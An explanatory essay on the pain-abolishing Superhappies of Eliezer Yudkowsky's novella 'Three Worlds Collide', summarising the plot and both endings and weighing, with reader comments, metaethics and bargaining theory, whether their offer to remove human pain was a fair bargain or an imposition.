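# The Superhappies: the pain-abolishing aliens of "Three Worlds Collide" and what their name stands for

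## The story and the aliens' offer

Writers on artificial intelligence now usually use "Superhappies" to mean a kind and far stronger power that would end people's suffering by changing what they are, whether or not they had asked. The name is mostly shorthand in arguments about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want.

The Superhappies come from *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella with no working AI in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI, published it in eight parts in 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. It is now on LessWrong, the forum he founded that year, which became the main meeting place of the online community that calls itself rationalist. *[SEQ RERUN] The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, part of a later rerun of his old posts by LessWrong members,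 dates the first part to 30 January.

Yudkowsky said he wrote the story to illustrate points about "naturalistic metaethics" and rational conduct in general. Metaethics asks what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes a moral claim true. A naturalistic answer appeals only to facts about the natural world, including minds, and not to a god or a moral law outside it. By his own account, the story was popular and widely criticised. The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts wrote *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009) while the instalments were still appearing. He admired the aliens' biology, and the story's absurdity reminded him of Douglas Adams.

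### Three species at a nova

The first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, opens in a future where AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked and biotechnology only partly did. People travel between stars through starlines, wormholes that appear near stars. The layout of the starline network bears no relation to ordinary space. Every world that humans have explored is beyond the range of Earth's telescopes, so people who lose a starline can't make the same trip through ordinary space. Most colonies are one jump from Earth.

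A research ship sets out from Huygens, one of these colonies, to learn why a starline has flared. At the far end, the crew find the debris of a nova and an alien ship that has also come to investigate. The nova had sent a pulse down every starline leading out of its system, alerting any civilisation with a world at the other end, so three species meet within days of each other.

Lord Akon chairs the human ship's command conference and has sole authority over its decisions. The Ship's Confessor belongs to an order sworn to guard the sanity of decision-makers and never to lead them. Only he carries a stunner, to be used on anyone who breaks down.

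The first aliens are crystalline and insect-like, with technology somewhat behind that of humans. The crew call them Babyeaters. A parent may spawn a hundred children and eat all but one, when the children are old enough to talk, run away and protest. The eaten children die slowly, because the hard crystal of their brains keeps working in the parent's stomach for about a month. The ship's psychologist reconstructs how this came about. The ancestral Babyeaters penned their young and farmed crystal to feed them, but could not grow enough for all, and the tribe did better when it culled some of them. It punished parents who spared a child as cheats. Honour and friendship later grew out of the same instincts, and the Babyeater word for "good" came to mean, literally, "to eat children". Their science would now allow them to bear one child at a time, but they have chosen not to.

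The Babyeaters are also peaceable and, in their way, well-meaning. They hold their fire on the human ship and send its crew a long, carefully composed argument for eating one's children. Yudkowsky uses them to make a point about metaethics. As the Confessor later explains to Akon, Babyeaters look for the babyeating thing to do. Their answer, like that of any other alien species, is not evidence about the right thing to do, because the aliens are not asking what humans ask when they use the word "right". On this view, the Babyeaters have made no error that a good enough argument could correct.

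The humans are still arguing over what to do about the children when a third ship appears.

### The Superhappies

The newcomers' ship looks to Akon like a blob covered in tentacles, and it sits in the nova's radiation without a shield. In their first message, the aliens tell the humans "we love you and we want you to be super happy" and ask them if they want to have sex.

This is an ordinary greeting given the senders' biology. Humans store inherited information in DNA and thoughts in networks of neurons, but the aliens use one system for both, so they exchange thoughts along with genes when they have sex. The crew suppose that the aliens had no other way of communicating even before they were intelligent. Sex, speech and empathy are a single act for them, with its own family of feelings. The main one, their nearest counterpart to love, is a feeling the translation program can only translate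 as "untranslatable 2". Their first spokesman weeps when he learns that humans keep genes and thoughts separate and so cannot feel it.

They feel what others feel, including pain. News of the Babyeater children disables their whole crew except for three *kiritsugu*, heirs to an old line of thinkers who gave up happiness to become better at helping. One of them, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, takes over the talks. She explains that when her people gained the technology, they eliminated the causes of suffering among themselves. Bodily pain, embarrassment, romantic conflict, crime and war no longer exist in their society. They do not communicate anything they disbelieve, which rules out humour, modesty and fiction as well as lies, and they have learned not to withhold information. She gives the humans a name for her species, the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People, which the human crew soon shorten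 to Superhappies.

The Superhappies devote themselves to intense pleasure, and their ship has a Pleasuring Center where the stricken crew go to recover. But they are also prepared to go to war for children on a distant planet. A wirehead, who produces pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, whatever is happening in the world, would have no reason to care about those children.

Human suffering troubles them for the same reason. Akon protests that humans chose to keep pain, and the Lady 3rd replies that human children did not. She says a child in pain doesn't think about what the pain means and only wants it to stop, and her people will stop it even if that takes 65,536 ships. She concedes that they could instead edit their own sympathy, replacing the shared pain with a painless urge to help. But they would do that only for a species they could not repair, and they can repair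 humans.

The ship's programmer estimates that Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans, based on how the delay before each reply grows with the reply's length. Comparing the visible technology of the two ships, he puts the Superhappies two hundred years ahead in human-equivalent thinking time. The psychologist suspects they took far fewer calendar years to get there. If they can pass on knowledge and skills through sex, each of them may carry the learning of all their Einsteins and Newtons, and she guesses that their Galileo lived about thirty years ago. The Superhappies' ship is absorbing the nova's dust and energy and growing by 2% an hour, fast enough to double in size and split in two every thirty-five hours.

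### The terms

Akon asks the Lady 3rd what her people intend to do. She describes their plan as a starting point for further negotiation, and it amounts to a merger of values. The three species are to combine and compromise their utility functions. A utility function is a ranking of outcomes, expressed in numbers, that describes what an agent wants: if the agent prefers one outcome to another, the preferred one gets the higher number. Bargainers normally leave their wants as they are and trade goods or promises. The Superhappies propose to trade changes in the wants themselves, with compensation for every change they demand, until each species finds the resulting civilisation good enough by its own lights. The terms are these:

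- The Babyeaters will eat their children only before the children become sentient. The Superhappies would alter the Babyeater life cycle so that self-awareness develops after the hunt. The young could still flee, scream and voice simple objections, with nobody inside to suffer.
- Humans and Superhappies will both bear extra infants and eat most of them, at almost the last stage before sentience. This is how they compensate the Babyeaters, since they are the two species that want the Babyeaters to change.
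- Humans and Babyeaters will give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- The Superhappies will come to want pleasures obtained in more complex ways, provided that their total pleasure does not fall significantly. They will learn to make art that humans find pleasing and acquire a sense of humour, though they still will not lie.
- Humans will accept untranslatable 2 as a gift. The Lady 3rd expects it to deepen what humans call love, and it would allow the two species to have sex with mechanical aids, which the Superhappies greatly desire.

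She thinks the Babyeaters will probably reject their part, in which case her people will impose it by force. She says of humanity only that she hopes it will be more reasonable. The Lord Pilot, another member of the command conference, answers with a flat no after the channel closes. The psychologist tells him she does not think the Superhappies were offering that option.

The ship's engineer then reports that he has found a physical constant in the Babyeaters' scientific archive that is ten orders of magnitude larger than the value in human textbooks. A test with the ship's own drive confirms the alien figure. Human physicists had evidently falsified theirs to hide the fact that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can turn a star into a supernova. The explosion also destroys the star's starlines. The Lord Pilot wants to wait for the Superhappies to leave and then blow up the star where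 the three ships met. This would kill the crew but put the rest of humanity out of the aliens' reach.

Akon reminds the others that neither the Superhappies nor humans would any longer be able to reach the Babyeaters, so the children would go on dying indefinitely. When the Lady 3rd calls for an answer, he warns her that he cannot speak for all humankind but says he is inclined to accept. She takes his decision as strong evidence of what other human leaders would decide. She then asks whether the humans are allied with the Babyeater ship. Akon blurts out that they are not, and the Superhappies destroy it at once to make the coming campaign easier. She tells him that the Superhappies will transform the Babyeaters first and humanity some weeks later.

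As the Superhappy ship departs, the Lord Pilot lunges across the room. The Confessor draws his stunner behind "his target", whom Yudkowsky leaves unnamed, and the fifth part breaks off mid-sentence.

### How readers chose between the endings

Yudkowsky first wrote an ending in which humanity submits, then noticed another possibility and wrote a second ending. He printed two continuations below the broken sentence. In the first, the Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot. Yudkowsky left the second blank and announced that it would become the True Ending only if somebody suggested it in the comments before he posted the first ending the next day. *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* and *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* date the two posts to 3 and 4 February.

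He took the scheme from visual novels, a form of interactive fiction in which one storyline often has both a "normal" and a "true" ending. He would publish the same three remaining parts in any case, so readers were deciding only which ending had really happened within the fiction. Some proposed warning the Babyeaters, or threatening the Superhappies with a supernova to get better terms. One suggested that humans hurt themselves until the Superhappies could no longer bear it and gave way. Others proposed stunning Akon or blowing up the star of Huygens, and these two ideas together made up the hidden answer. The second ending therefore became the true one, though readers have never agreed that it is the better outcome.

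In the Normal Ending the ship goes home and humanity waits. A quarter of the crew kill themselves when they learn of the pact and what it requires of humanity. The proportion on Earth is probably larger, but what remains of the government refuses to publish figures. Many parents take their children with them, against government orders. People hide the deaths from the Superhappies, who would have tried to prevent them, because nobody is willing to negotiate away that last alternative. When the fleet arrives, its ships, which were pulsating blobs at the first encounter, are iridescent crystal, beautiful to humans and Babyeaters alike, because the Superhappies have already begun to keep their side of the bargain. Akon pinches his arm to feel pain one last time and goes aboard. Yudkowsky ends the scene with "And he lived happily ever after."

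In the True Ending, the Confessor stuns Akon. He admits that Akon was sane, but Akon was honest and would have kept his word to the Superhappies, and the Confessor could not allow that. He breaks his order's vow, takes command and sends the ship back to Huygens to destroy the colony's star.

His choice of star avoids Akon's objection. The three ships met in a system with starlines to the Superhappies, the Babyeaters, and Huygens, which leads on to Earth. A supernova there would have severed all three lines, but one at Huygens cuts off only the human branch, so the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeater children. Some readers objected that a species expanding so quickly would soon find another route to humanity. Yudkowsky replied that a second meeting was exceedingly unlikely in a network unrelated to ordinary space.

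The Lord Pilot's plan at the junction would have killed one crew, whereas the deaths at Huygens would come from a population of fifteen billion.

The crew give them three hours and forty-one minutes. They broadcast the warning as a contract on the colony's prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, and to show that they mean it they stake nearly everything they own. The president of the Huygens Central Clearinghouse calls the ship and works out what they are planning. Eight hours would be enough to bring ships from Earth and empty the planet, she tells them, but in under four she cannot get even a tenth of its children away. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, and her own Confessor stuns her in turn. The crew do not know how closely the Superhappies are following. (In the Normal Ending a Superhappy ambassadorial ship arrives hard on their heels, so the haste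 has some basis.)

The Lord Pilot ends the ship's last report with a toast: "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" Then the star erupts and the starline to Earth closes. Ships full of children are still at the transit point, seconds too late, because their crews had stayed to load a few more. The blast reaches the Confessor and his companions nine minutes later and cuts him off mid-word.

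## Would a life without pain be a loss?

In the True Ending, the crew kill billions of people to keep humanity as it is. Whether anything could justify that depends partly on whether people who could no longer feel pain would have lost something worth keeping. Yudkowsky had written about this question before the story appeared, with less certainty than the True Ending might suggest.

### Values other than happiness

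In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real work could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

Yudkowsky refuses the pill even though it offers more happiness for less effort, and he concludes from this that he wants the discovery as well as the joy. In his view, full value needs both. He would not care about a screensaver drawing beautiful pictures that nobody sees, and he considers joy in a discovery that never happened no better. He would be disturbed if people fell in love with simulated partners who had no minds, even if they never found out. He also cares whether people reached a good state by their own efforts or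 because something more powerful steered them there.

He lists art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship among his terminal values, things he wants for their own sake, and says that none of them reduces to anything else. This idea underlies complexity of value, the claim that what humans care about cannot be reduced to one simple thing such as pleasure.

One commenter objected that people pursue art or science because it makes them happy, so happiness is always their final reason. The essay already answers this with an example. When Yudkowsky takes an ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he feels less pain, but that need not be his only reason for taking it, or even the main one. To show that happiness is the sole value, one would have to show that no other consequence counts in any decision, which is much harder than showing that happiness usually plays a part. The commenter partly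 conceded this by suggesting that happiness might be the final reason by definition. But if being happy just means getting what one wants, the claim is true of everybody, and we can't use it to predict who would take the pill.

The argument from complexity of value counts against a life of nothing but pleasure, but it doesn't show that pain is worth keeping. Someone can value friendship, science and freedom for their own sake and still think a toothache is simply bad. Complexity of value is a reason to refuse the Superhappies' offer only if they would reduce human life to pleasure or if removing pain would damage the other things people value.

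### Are the Superhappies wireheads?

The Confessor encourages Akon to think of the offer as a life of only pleasure. When Akon wonders whether humanity took a wrong turn, the Confessor asks if he would prefer to be free of pain and sorrow and have sex all day long. Akon says not really. In the comments on *Interlude with the Confessor*, the part of the story containing this conversation, one reader replied only "False dilemma", and another asked for a healthy, painless life with sex as a leisure activity. A third said that the Superhappies "aren't wireheads", because they explore the universe and learn things while super happy, and that such a life sounded attractive.

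All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a wiki about storytelling, contrasts the Superhappies with the usual picture of wireheading, a rat that presses a pedal to stimulate its own brain until it dies. The page notes that it has no citation for the experiment. People find wireheading repellent because a wirehead gives up friends, creative work and discoveries about the outside world. The Superhappies have all of these, and they came to the nova for the same reason the humans did. The old comparison between a dissatisfied Socrates and a satisfied pig therefore doesn't fit them. The page replaces the pig with a satisfied Archimedes, which makes it much harder to say why anyone should prefer to be Socrates.

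*Wireheading Done Right* (2016), an essay from the blog Qualia Computing, uses the word "wirehead" more widely, for any being that has changed its reward architecture in order to be happy all the time. That would seem to include the Superhappies. But the essay defends wireheading and counts only the pedal-pressing kind as a failure. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres produce pleasure that does not seem to fade, and mice that can stimulate themselves this way neglect food and sleep. The essay instead proposes a brain in which each kind of euphoria makes a different kind easier to reach. Its imaginary wireheads are energetic in the morning, creative in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. They keep learning and never feel compelled to stay in one state. If the word covers people like these, calling the Superhappies wireheads is no longer an objection to them.

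A narrower worry is that the Superhappies protect their total pleasure when they bargain, even though they do many things besides enjoying themselves. They agree to want more complex pleasures only if that total does not fall significantly. They also have no fiction or jokes, so a human who became exactly like them would lose things that Yudkowsky values.

Under the Superhappies' offer, Akon expected people to keep art, stories and love, and the Superhappies were to learn humour from humans. Apart from the clause about eating infants, the offer required humans to give up only bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble. The case for refusing it therefore depends on what these three do for people.

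### What pain does

Yudkowsky discussed abolishing pain in *Serious Stories* (2009), three weeks before *Three Worlds Collide* began to appear. The essay starts from the advice that fiction writers must make their characters suffer. If a world without pain contains no stories worth reading, perhaps nobody would want to live there. Yudkowsky doesn't accept this as it stands, because a good story and a good life are judged by different standards. For example, most people's lives are no emptier for the lack of assassins shooting at them.

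Yudkowsky then asks whether removing pain would work, or whether the mildest discomfort would become the new agony. George Orwell suspected that people can imagine happiness only by contrast, as relief from effort or pain. An ideal agent with a utility function would not have this problem. Adding a trillion to the value of every outcome gives mathematically the same utility function, because the differences between outcomes stay the same, and so does every choice the agent makes. But human brains have separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, so it makes sense to ask what would happen if one set were gone. Yudkowsky guesses that pain could give way to a painless urge to avoid harm, and that pleasures could stay intense without suffering to compare them with.

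The philosopher David Pearce wants to make this change in the real world. He is an abolitionist about suffering, which means he thinks people should use biotechnology to end involuntary suffering. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Pearce predicts that nanotechnology and genetic engineering "will abolish suffering in all sentient life". He would replace pain with "a motivational system based on heritable gradients of bliss". Because of these gradients, people would still find some experiences better than others and steer away from the worse ones, but even the worst would only be less blissful. Pearce expects the world's last unpleasant experience to be "a precisely dateable event".

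According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Pearce considers the project "ethically mandatory" on utilitarian grounds. The article cites an opinion in an 1847 American medical journal that pain was vital to surgery. Pearce thinks the belief that people need emotional pain may one day sound just as quaint.

People born unable to feel pain have nothing to replace it, so they burn themselves, bite their tongues and walk on broken bones, and some die young from injuries or infections they did not notice. Yudkowsky writes in *Serious Stories* that they have to inspect themselves for cuts and burns. He adds that he has never heard of any of them finding a lack of pleasure intolerable, which would be odd if this lack took pain's place as the worst feeling.

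Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels little pain or anxiety, is a more encouraging case. Doctors took an interest in her in her sixties, when she needed very little pain relief after a hand operation. Habib and colleagues described her in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, but she had burned and cut herself without feeling it, and she reported memory lapses. They linked her condition to two genetic changes that seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. We can't tell from one case how other people with the same changes would fare, or how much of her temperament comes from them. The Far Out Initiative, named after one of the genes involved, was set up to find ways to give other people and animals similar protection.

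These cases support Pearce's point that a warning that doesn't hurt might do the job of bodily pain, but they count against switching pain off without a replacement. They are much weaker evidence about embarrassment and heartbreak, which concern other people rather than damage to the body. Someone with low anxiety may still be able to feel ashamed, or to grieve when a lover leaves.

One reader of the story argued that people without shame and guilt would behave worse, so the Superhappies would have to remove aggression too. Each fix would require another, until people thought like Superhappies with a few human values left over. Yudkowsky has a similar worry in *Serious Stories*, where he does not know how many large pieces one could take out of human nature before the rest collapsed into something simpler.

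Other readers made this a condition of accepting. They wanted the Superhappies to guarantee that the change would leave human sympathy and development intact and that the infants to be eaten would never have been conscious. The story gives some reason to doubt that the aliens could. Their first message included a scene of a baby being pushed back into its mother, because they assumed that humans enjoy childbirth as they do. The Lady 3rd also admits that her people are still working out how humans can prefer pleasure to pain and yet defend pain in their theories. But they learn quickly. Her cultural translator goes from version 2 when she first appears to version 16 on her next call, when Akon finds her much easier to talk to.

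Even a flawless operation might remove something valuable if grief is part of caring about people. Akon makes this argument to the Lady 3rd. If her people did not hurt when others hurt, he asks, wouldn't they feel less like the people they wanted to be? She says he has misread them, because they have a general ability to feel what others feel and never thought to complicate it by leaving out pain. An abolitionist could add that caring consists of what people notice and will do for each other, and that a painless urge to help would preserve both.

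That reply is less convincing when there is nothing left to do. In the last minutes of the True Ending, the ship's engineer is in anguish over destroying his home planet, and a colleague suggests that he have himself stunned. He refuses, because "if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right". His pain can't help anyone now, but one may still think that a man who felt fine at that moment would not have taken in what he had done. A man with a broken finger can understand that it is broken without feeling pain, so someone could accept the Superhappies' view of bodily pain and reject their view of grief.

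In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky prefers a world somewhere between the present one and Pearce's. He would remove the kind of pain that grinds people down and make people stronger, so that there might be "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". He calls this the path of courage, then wonders if he likes it only because it is the smaller change. A child who grew up in that world would not remember the evils it had removed, and might want to abolish heartbreak next. He ends the essay by saying he doesn't know whether there is any point in delaying the last step. The Superhappies never offer the crew this middle course, and a reader who favours it can believe that the story's humans kept too much pain and that the aliens would have removed too much.

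### Does the aliens' confidence count against us?

When Akon begins to doubt, he thinks of a ten-year-old with a broken finger, screaming while adults only partially numb the area, and can't see why humans do this. The Confessor tells him that meeting the Superhappies should not make him any more worried, because they, like the Babyeaters, are not asking what humans ask when they use the word "should". He also reminds Akon that human brains generate an error signal whenever someone who looks human disagrees.

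The Confessor's argument is sound as a point about evidence, if one grants the metaethics. When two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, both have a reason to check their work. If they were adding different columns, the disagreement gives neither of them a reason to check, but it doesn't show that either total is correct. Likewise, the argument removes one ground for doubt but doesn't justify letting the child with the broken finger suffer. It explains why the two species may never persuade each other, but a human who wants to refuse still needs a reason.

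The Lady 3rd appeals to things she thinks humans already want, including pleasure, truth, peace and the absence of pain. If humans do want these things, an argument that starts from them is relevant to whether a life without pain would be a loss for humans, no matter who makes it or why.

The Confessor does give a reason for refusing, which is that Akon would not want such a life. "You have judged," he says. "What else is there?" But Akon has just admitted that he has only gone along with his society and never thought the matter through. People can be wrong about what they value, and Akon's reluctant "not really" to a loaded question is weak evidence of what he values. The Confessor himself says that humanity nearly took the Superhappies' path. He tried to take it in his youth, when he was selling hard drugs, but by his own account he "wasn't a very competent neuroengineer".

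His argument also gives no reason to dismiss other humans who disagree. Readers of the story in 2009 meant by "should" whatever humans mean by it, and many of them would have accepted the Superhappies' offer.

### Readers who would have accepted

All The Tropes calls a preference for the Normal Ending one of the most common reactions to the story. The comment threads don't measure how common this preference was, because only people who felt like writing took part, but they do include people's reasons for it.

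The deaths at Huygens swayed some readers. One would have refused the Superhappies' changes if offered them as a gift, but could not see preferring the deaths of fifteen billion people. On this view, a painless life may be a loss, but one far too small to justify the True Ending. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky never gives the total human population. If it ran to trillions, suicides in the Normal Ending could outnumber the dead of Huygens. But those people would have died from fear of the change, and their deaths would not show that the fear was justified. Akon, waiting on Earth, shares the fear but cannot understand the suicides, and he asks himself whether being dead is a smaller change.

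Some readers attribute the attachment to pain to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. One remarked that people change anyway, since a twenty-five-year-old is very different from the five-year-old they once were. *Serious Stories* gives a better argument for the same conclusion. Nobody designed the world to contain the right amount of pain, so it almost certainly contains too much or too little, and too little seems unlikely. This is a strong case for reducing pain, but it doesn't show that the right amount is none, and it supports the path of courage as much as Pearce's programme.

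Others thought the sacrifice might achieve nothing, because the Superhappies would find humanity again. Even if Yudkowsky is right that they would not, humans had met two alien species in a matter of days and could expect to meet a third, which might be just as advanced and much less kind. One reader wanted the Superhappies' technology as a defence against such a species, which is a reason to take the deal even if a life without pain would be worse. But another reader, who otherwise doubted that the compromise would be very bad, pointed out that a species that merged its values with those of everyone it met would eventually have hardly any of its own left.

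## Was the offer a fair bargain or an imposition?

Someone who would gladly give up pain may still object to having it removed without their consent. The Superhappies ask for humanity's answer, but the crew do not believe a refusal would stop them. The crew's right to complain depends partly on what they were planning to do to the Babyeaters.

### The humans' own plan

While Akon talks with the Confessor, the rest of the crew suggest ways to save the Babyeater children, and the command conference turns the best ideas into a plan. Humans would ask the Superhappies for a way to alter the living children so that they never grow up wanting to eat their own young. They would sterilise the adults and imprison any who could not be sterilised and would not surrender. If prison cost too much, they would kill most of the adults and keep enough alive to preserve the culture for the children. The Superhappies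 would supply the technology for the invasion, and humans would supply the labour and capital.

The humans' plan offers the Babyeaters nothing in return. Akon calls it "not too bad", but says it doesn't settle what the Superhappies are supposed to do with humans. Many of the crew had already raised this problem. After hearing the Superhappies' terms, Akon concedes that they offered humans more than humans were going to offer the Babyeaters. He suspects the Superhappies would have proposed the same thing from a weaker position, whereas humans in a stronger position might simply have enforced their will.

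Humans who want to change the Babyeaters by force but refuse to be changed themselves need a principle that separates the two cases. A ban on altering another species by force would protect humanity but leave the Babyeater children to die. If a species could instead intervene whenever it found its neighbours' conduct unbearable, humans could save the children, but the Superhappies could also change humanity. The obvious middle ground is a threshold of harm. Babyeater parents kill nearly all their children, slowly, while human children suffer injuries such as broken fingers but grow up. One can hold without contradiction that force is justified against mass killing but not against embarrassment. The Superhappies would set the threshold lower, so this argument probably wouldn't persuade them, but it gives humans a reason to resist.

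Michael Vassar, commenting on the third part of the story, thought the two cases were not parallel. He argued that the Superhappies' values appeal to humans, who can wonder whether the Superhappies' way of life expresses what they care about better than their own does. Human values don't appeal to Babyeaters in this way, so humans do not face the same threat to their values. Another reader replied that Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too and would avoid inflicting it outside the cull, but they care more about the cull, much as humans care more about the right to decide for themselves than about avoiding a certain amount of pain.

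The reply makes the cases look more alike, but Vassar's observation still matters. Many human readers volunteered for the Superhappies' changes, while nobody in the story finds a Babyeater who wants to stop eating children. But if the Superhappies' way of life really attracts humans, the aliens had less need for force, because they could have invited volunteers.

### Deciding for children

When Akon says that humans chose to keep pain, the Lady 3rd answers, "That matters less to our values than to yours." She then adds that human children never made the choice. Akon cannot easily dismiss this second point, because he has just used the same argument about the Babyeaters, telling her that humans could respect the adults' choices but not abandon the children, who were unwilling victims.

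The Lady 3rd's argument relies on consent by proxy, in which one person decides for another who cannot, as parents usually do for children. She thinks human parents have done this badly by making children live under a philosophy of pain that no child holds. She concludes that her people may answer the child's own plea instead. She is right that a screaming child has not chosen a character-building experience, but children also scream at injections, and adults go ahead because they expect the child to be glad of it later.

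Later approval is a poor guide here, because each upbringing produces adults who endorse that upbringing. A person who grew up with pain may defend it. A person whom the Superhappies altered in infancy would presumably approve of the alteration, and a Babyeater who survives the cull grows up to approve of the cull.

One commenter took the argument from children much further, wanting the aliens to invite every human infant to leave its parents and expecting every infant to accept. He said humans who disliked this could create new people as adults instead. Others objected that children are rarely keen to leave their parents and that an infant's mind isn't developed enough to consent to anything.

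Even if the Lady 3rd is right about children, her argument doesn't apply to adults who want to stay as they are. Two readers discussed a similar issue while arguing about the Babyeaters. One said that changing a person completely against their will is murder even if the body survives, and that doing it to a whole species is genocide. The other replied that a rescuer could separate adults from the young and alter only those who were not yet sentient, so that no existing mind would change.

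Another reader suggested a similar arrangement for humans, in which pain would be off by default and people could choose to switch it on. No child would suffer for an adult's beliefs, and adults could keep whatever they valued in pain. Neither Akon nor the Lady 3rd mentions anything like it.

### What happens if humanity says no

The mathematician John Nash gave bargaining its standard mathematical treatment in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). His theory starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no deal is made. A deal benefits a party only if it leaves them better off than that. Selling a house for half its value is a bad deal for an owner who could have kept it, but a good one if the bank was about to seize the house and pay nothing.

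Some invented numbers show how much this matters to the Superhappies' offer. Higher numbers mean outcomes that a species likes better.

| Outcome | Humans | Superhappies |
|---|---:|---:|
| The Superhappies leave humans alone | 100 | 50 |
| Each person controls a pain switch | 105 | 75 |
| Humans accept the offer | 60 | 90 |
| The Superhappies force the change and pay nothing | 40 | 95 |

Suppose first that a refusal would leave humans as they are. Compared with that outcome, the offer makes humans 40 worse off and the Superhappies 40 better off. Only the switch benefits both sides, humans by 5 and the Superhappies by 25. Nash showed that only one solution meets a few plausible conditions, the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. One condition is that no other available deal would be better for both sides. Another is that changing the arbitrary scale of either side's numbers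 must not change the solution. Here his solution is the switch, with a product of 125, and no lottery between the outcomes gives a larger product.

Now suppose that the Superhappies would answer a refusal with force. The offer gains humans 20 and costs the Superhappies 5. The switch would gain humans 65 but cost the Superhappies 20. Since force is already the Superhappies' favourite outcome, no deal can benefit both, and a purely self-interested bargainer in their position would not pay for humanity's agreement. (The sizes of the two sides' gains can't be compared, because a human point and a Superhappy point have no common unit. Whether each side gains or loses does not depend on the units.)

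People who call the offer generous compare it with what the Superhappies could have done instead, while people who call it an imposition compare it with what humans had before the aliens arrived. A robbery victim also does better by handing over the wallet than by being shot, but that doesn't make the exchange fair. Still, a defender of the Superhappies can ask why humans were entitled to go on as before if that meant letting children suffer. Few readers would grant the Babyeaters the same entitlement. The choice of baseline therefore depends on how bad human pain is, which bargaining theory can't settle.

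*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, helps to explain why weak parties get poor terms. In its example, two groups race to control the first artificial general intelligence. One wants to preserve ecosystems, and the other wants to eliminate them because wild animals suffer in them. Each group has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race. Both would do better with any compromise worth more than 50 to each of them. A group more likely to win could hold out for more. The essay concedes that this violates ordinary ideas of fairness, under which everyone deserves an equal say, but treats it as unavoidable. By this reasoning, a species with no hope of winning should expect almost nothing, and the Superhappies offer humanity more than that.

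### Why the Superhappies pay

The Superhappies may have had more to fear from humanity than the crew realised. Akon assumes that both alien species know how easily a ship can destroy a star. Yudkowsky later explained in the comments that the Superhappies let the human ship go partly because they were unsure whether destroying it would prompt Huygens to blow itself up.

In the invented example, suppose humans might respond to force by cutting the starline, which would give the Superhappies 50, the same as if they had left humans alone. If the chance of that is above one in nine, force is worth less to the Superhappies than the 90 they get from the offer, so compensating humans is ordinary prudence. The chance would have to exceed four in nine for them to prefer the switch over force. The crew never use this leverage, because they are hiding their plan to destroy a star. One reader thought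 both species could have done better than the True Ending if humans had been able to reveal the threat without being shot first.

Kindness is another possible motive, and Yudkowsky described the Superhappies as about as nice as aliens could be while still opposing human values. But their utility function should already include kindness. If they cared enough about compensating humans, they would rate the offer above force, and the 90 and the 95 would have to be swapped. The offer would then benefit both sides even compared with forced change.

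A third possibility is that the Superhappies treat weaker species as they hope stronger ones will treat them. Akon reasons similarly when he refuses to fire on the Babyeater ship. He compares the encounter to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When he tells the Lady 3rd that he spared the Babyeaters because they had spared him, she concludes that humans are "symmetrists". One reader opposed a war on the Babyeaters for a similar reason, asking how he would want the next, stronger species to deal with humanity.

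Weak species cannot repay strong ones, but Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* offers strong species a reason to help them anyway. It starts with a game in which twenty people who think alike and cannot communicate each choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by taking than by giving. But if all twenty reason their way to the same choice, they get $38 each by giving and only $5 each by taking. A player who expects the others to think as they do therefore has a reason to give.

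Oesterheld applies this to agents who will never meet. Agents who help those who cannot help them back make it more likely that others who reason similarly, and who can help them, will do the same. For the Superhappies, compensating humans would be evidence that a more powerful species will compensate the Superhappies. This works only if that species decides in much the same way, and the story gives them little reason to expect that, since the first two species they meet disagree with them about nearly everything.

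Such a policy also leaves open what good treatment is. According to Yudkowsky, the Superhappies have little attachment to their current personalities or to individual choice. They might be content for a stronger species to change them and compensate them for it, so they do this to others. Humans would rather decide for themselves. George Bernard Shaw warned against treating others as you would like to be treated, because their tastes may differ. Oesterheld recommends giving weight to the other agents' utility functions, which here would include the human wish to choose.

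### An offer its author expects to fail

The Lady 3rd predicts that the Babyeaters will reject her terms, and later reports that the talks with them failed "as predicted". Several readers thought this showed that the terms were unfair. One argued that the Superhappies should have raised the payment until the Babyeaters would accept, even if the Superhappies themselves would then refuse. The two sides could then have bargained over the gap. Another reader asked how people would judge powerful Babyeaters who proposed a one-sided compromise to a weak Superhappy ship and destroyed it for declining.

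Yudkowsky answered that the Superhappies believed they had already offered to cooperate by proposing a compromise between utility functions, and that the Babyeaters had betrayed them first by turning it down. But there are many possible compromises between two utility functions, and a party can reject one without rejecting compromise.

A fair bargain also has to give each side something it values. As their concession to the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would eat infants that have no minds. But the Babyeaters honour the cull as a sacrifice of children they love, and a parent who eats a mindless infant gives up much less. One reader similarly complained on humanity's behalf that alien art and jokes were worth next to nothing compared with people's identity.

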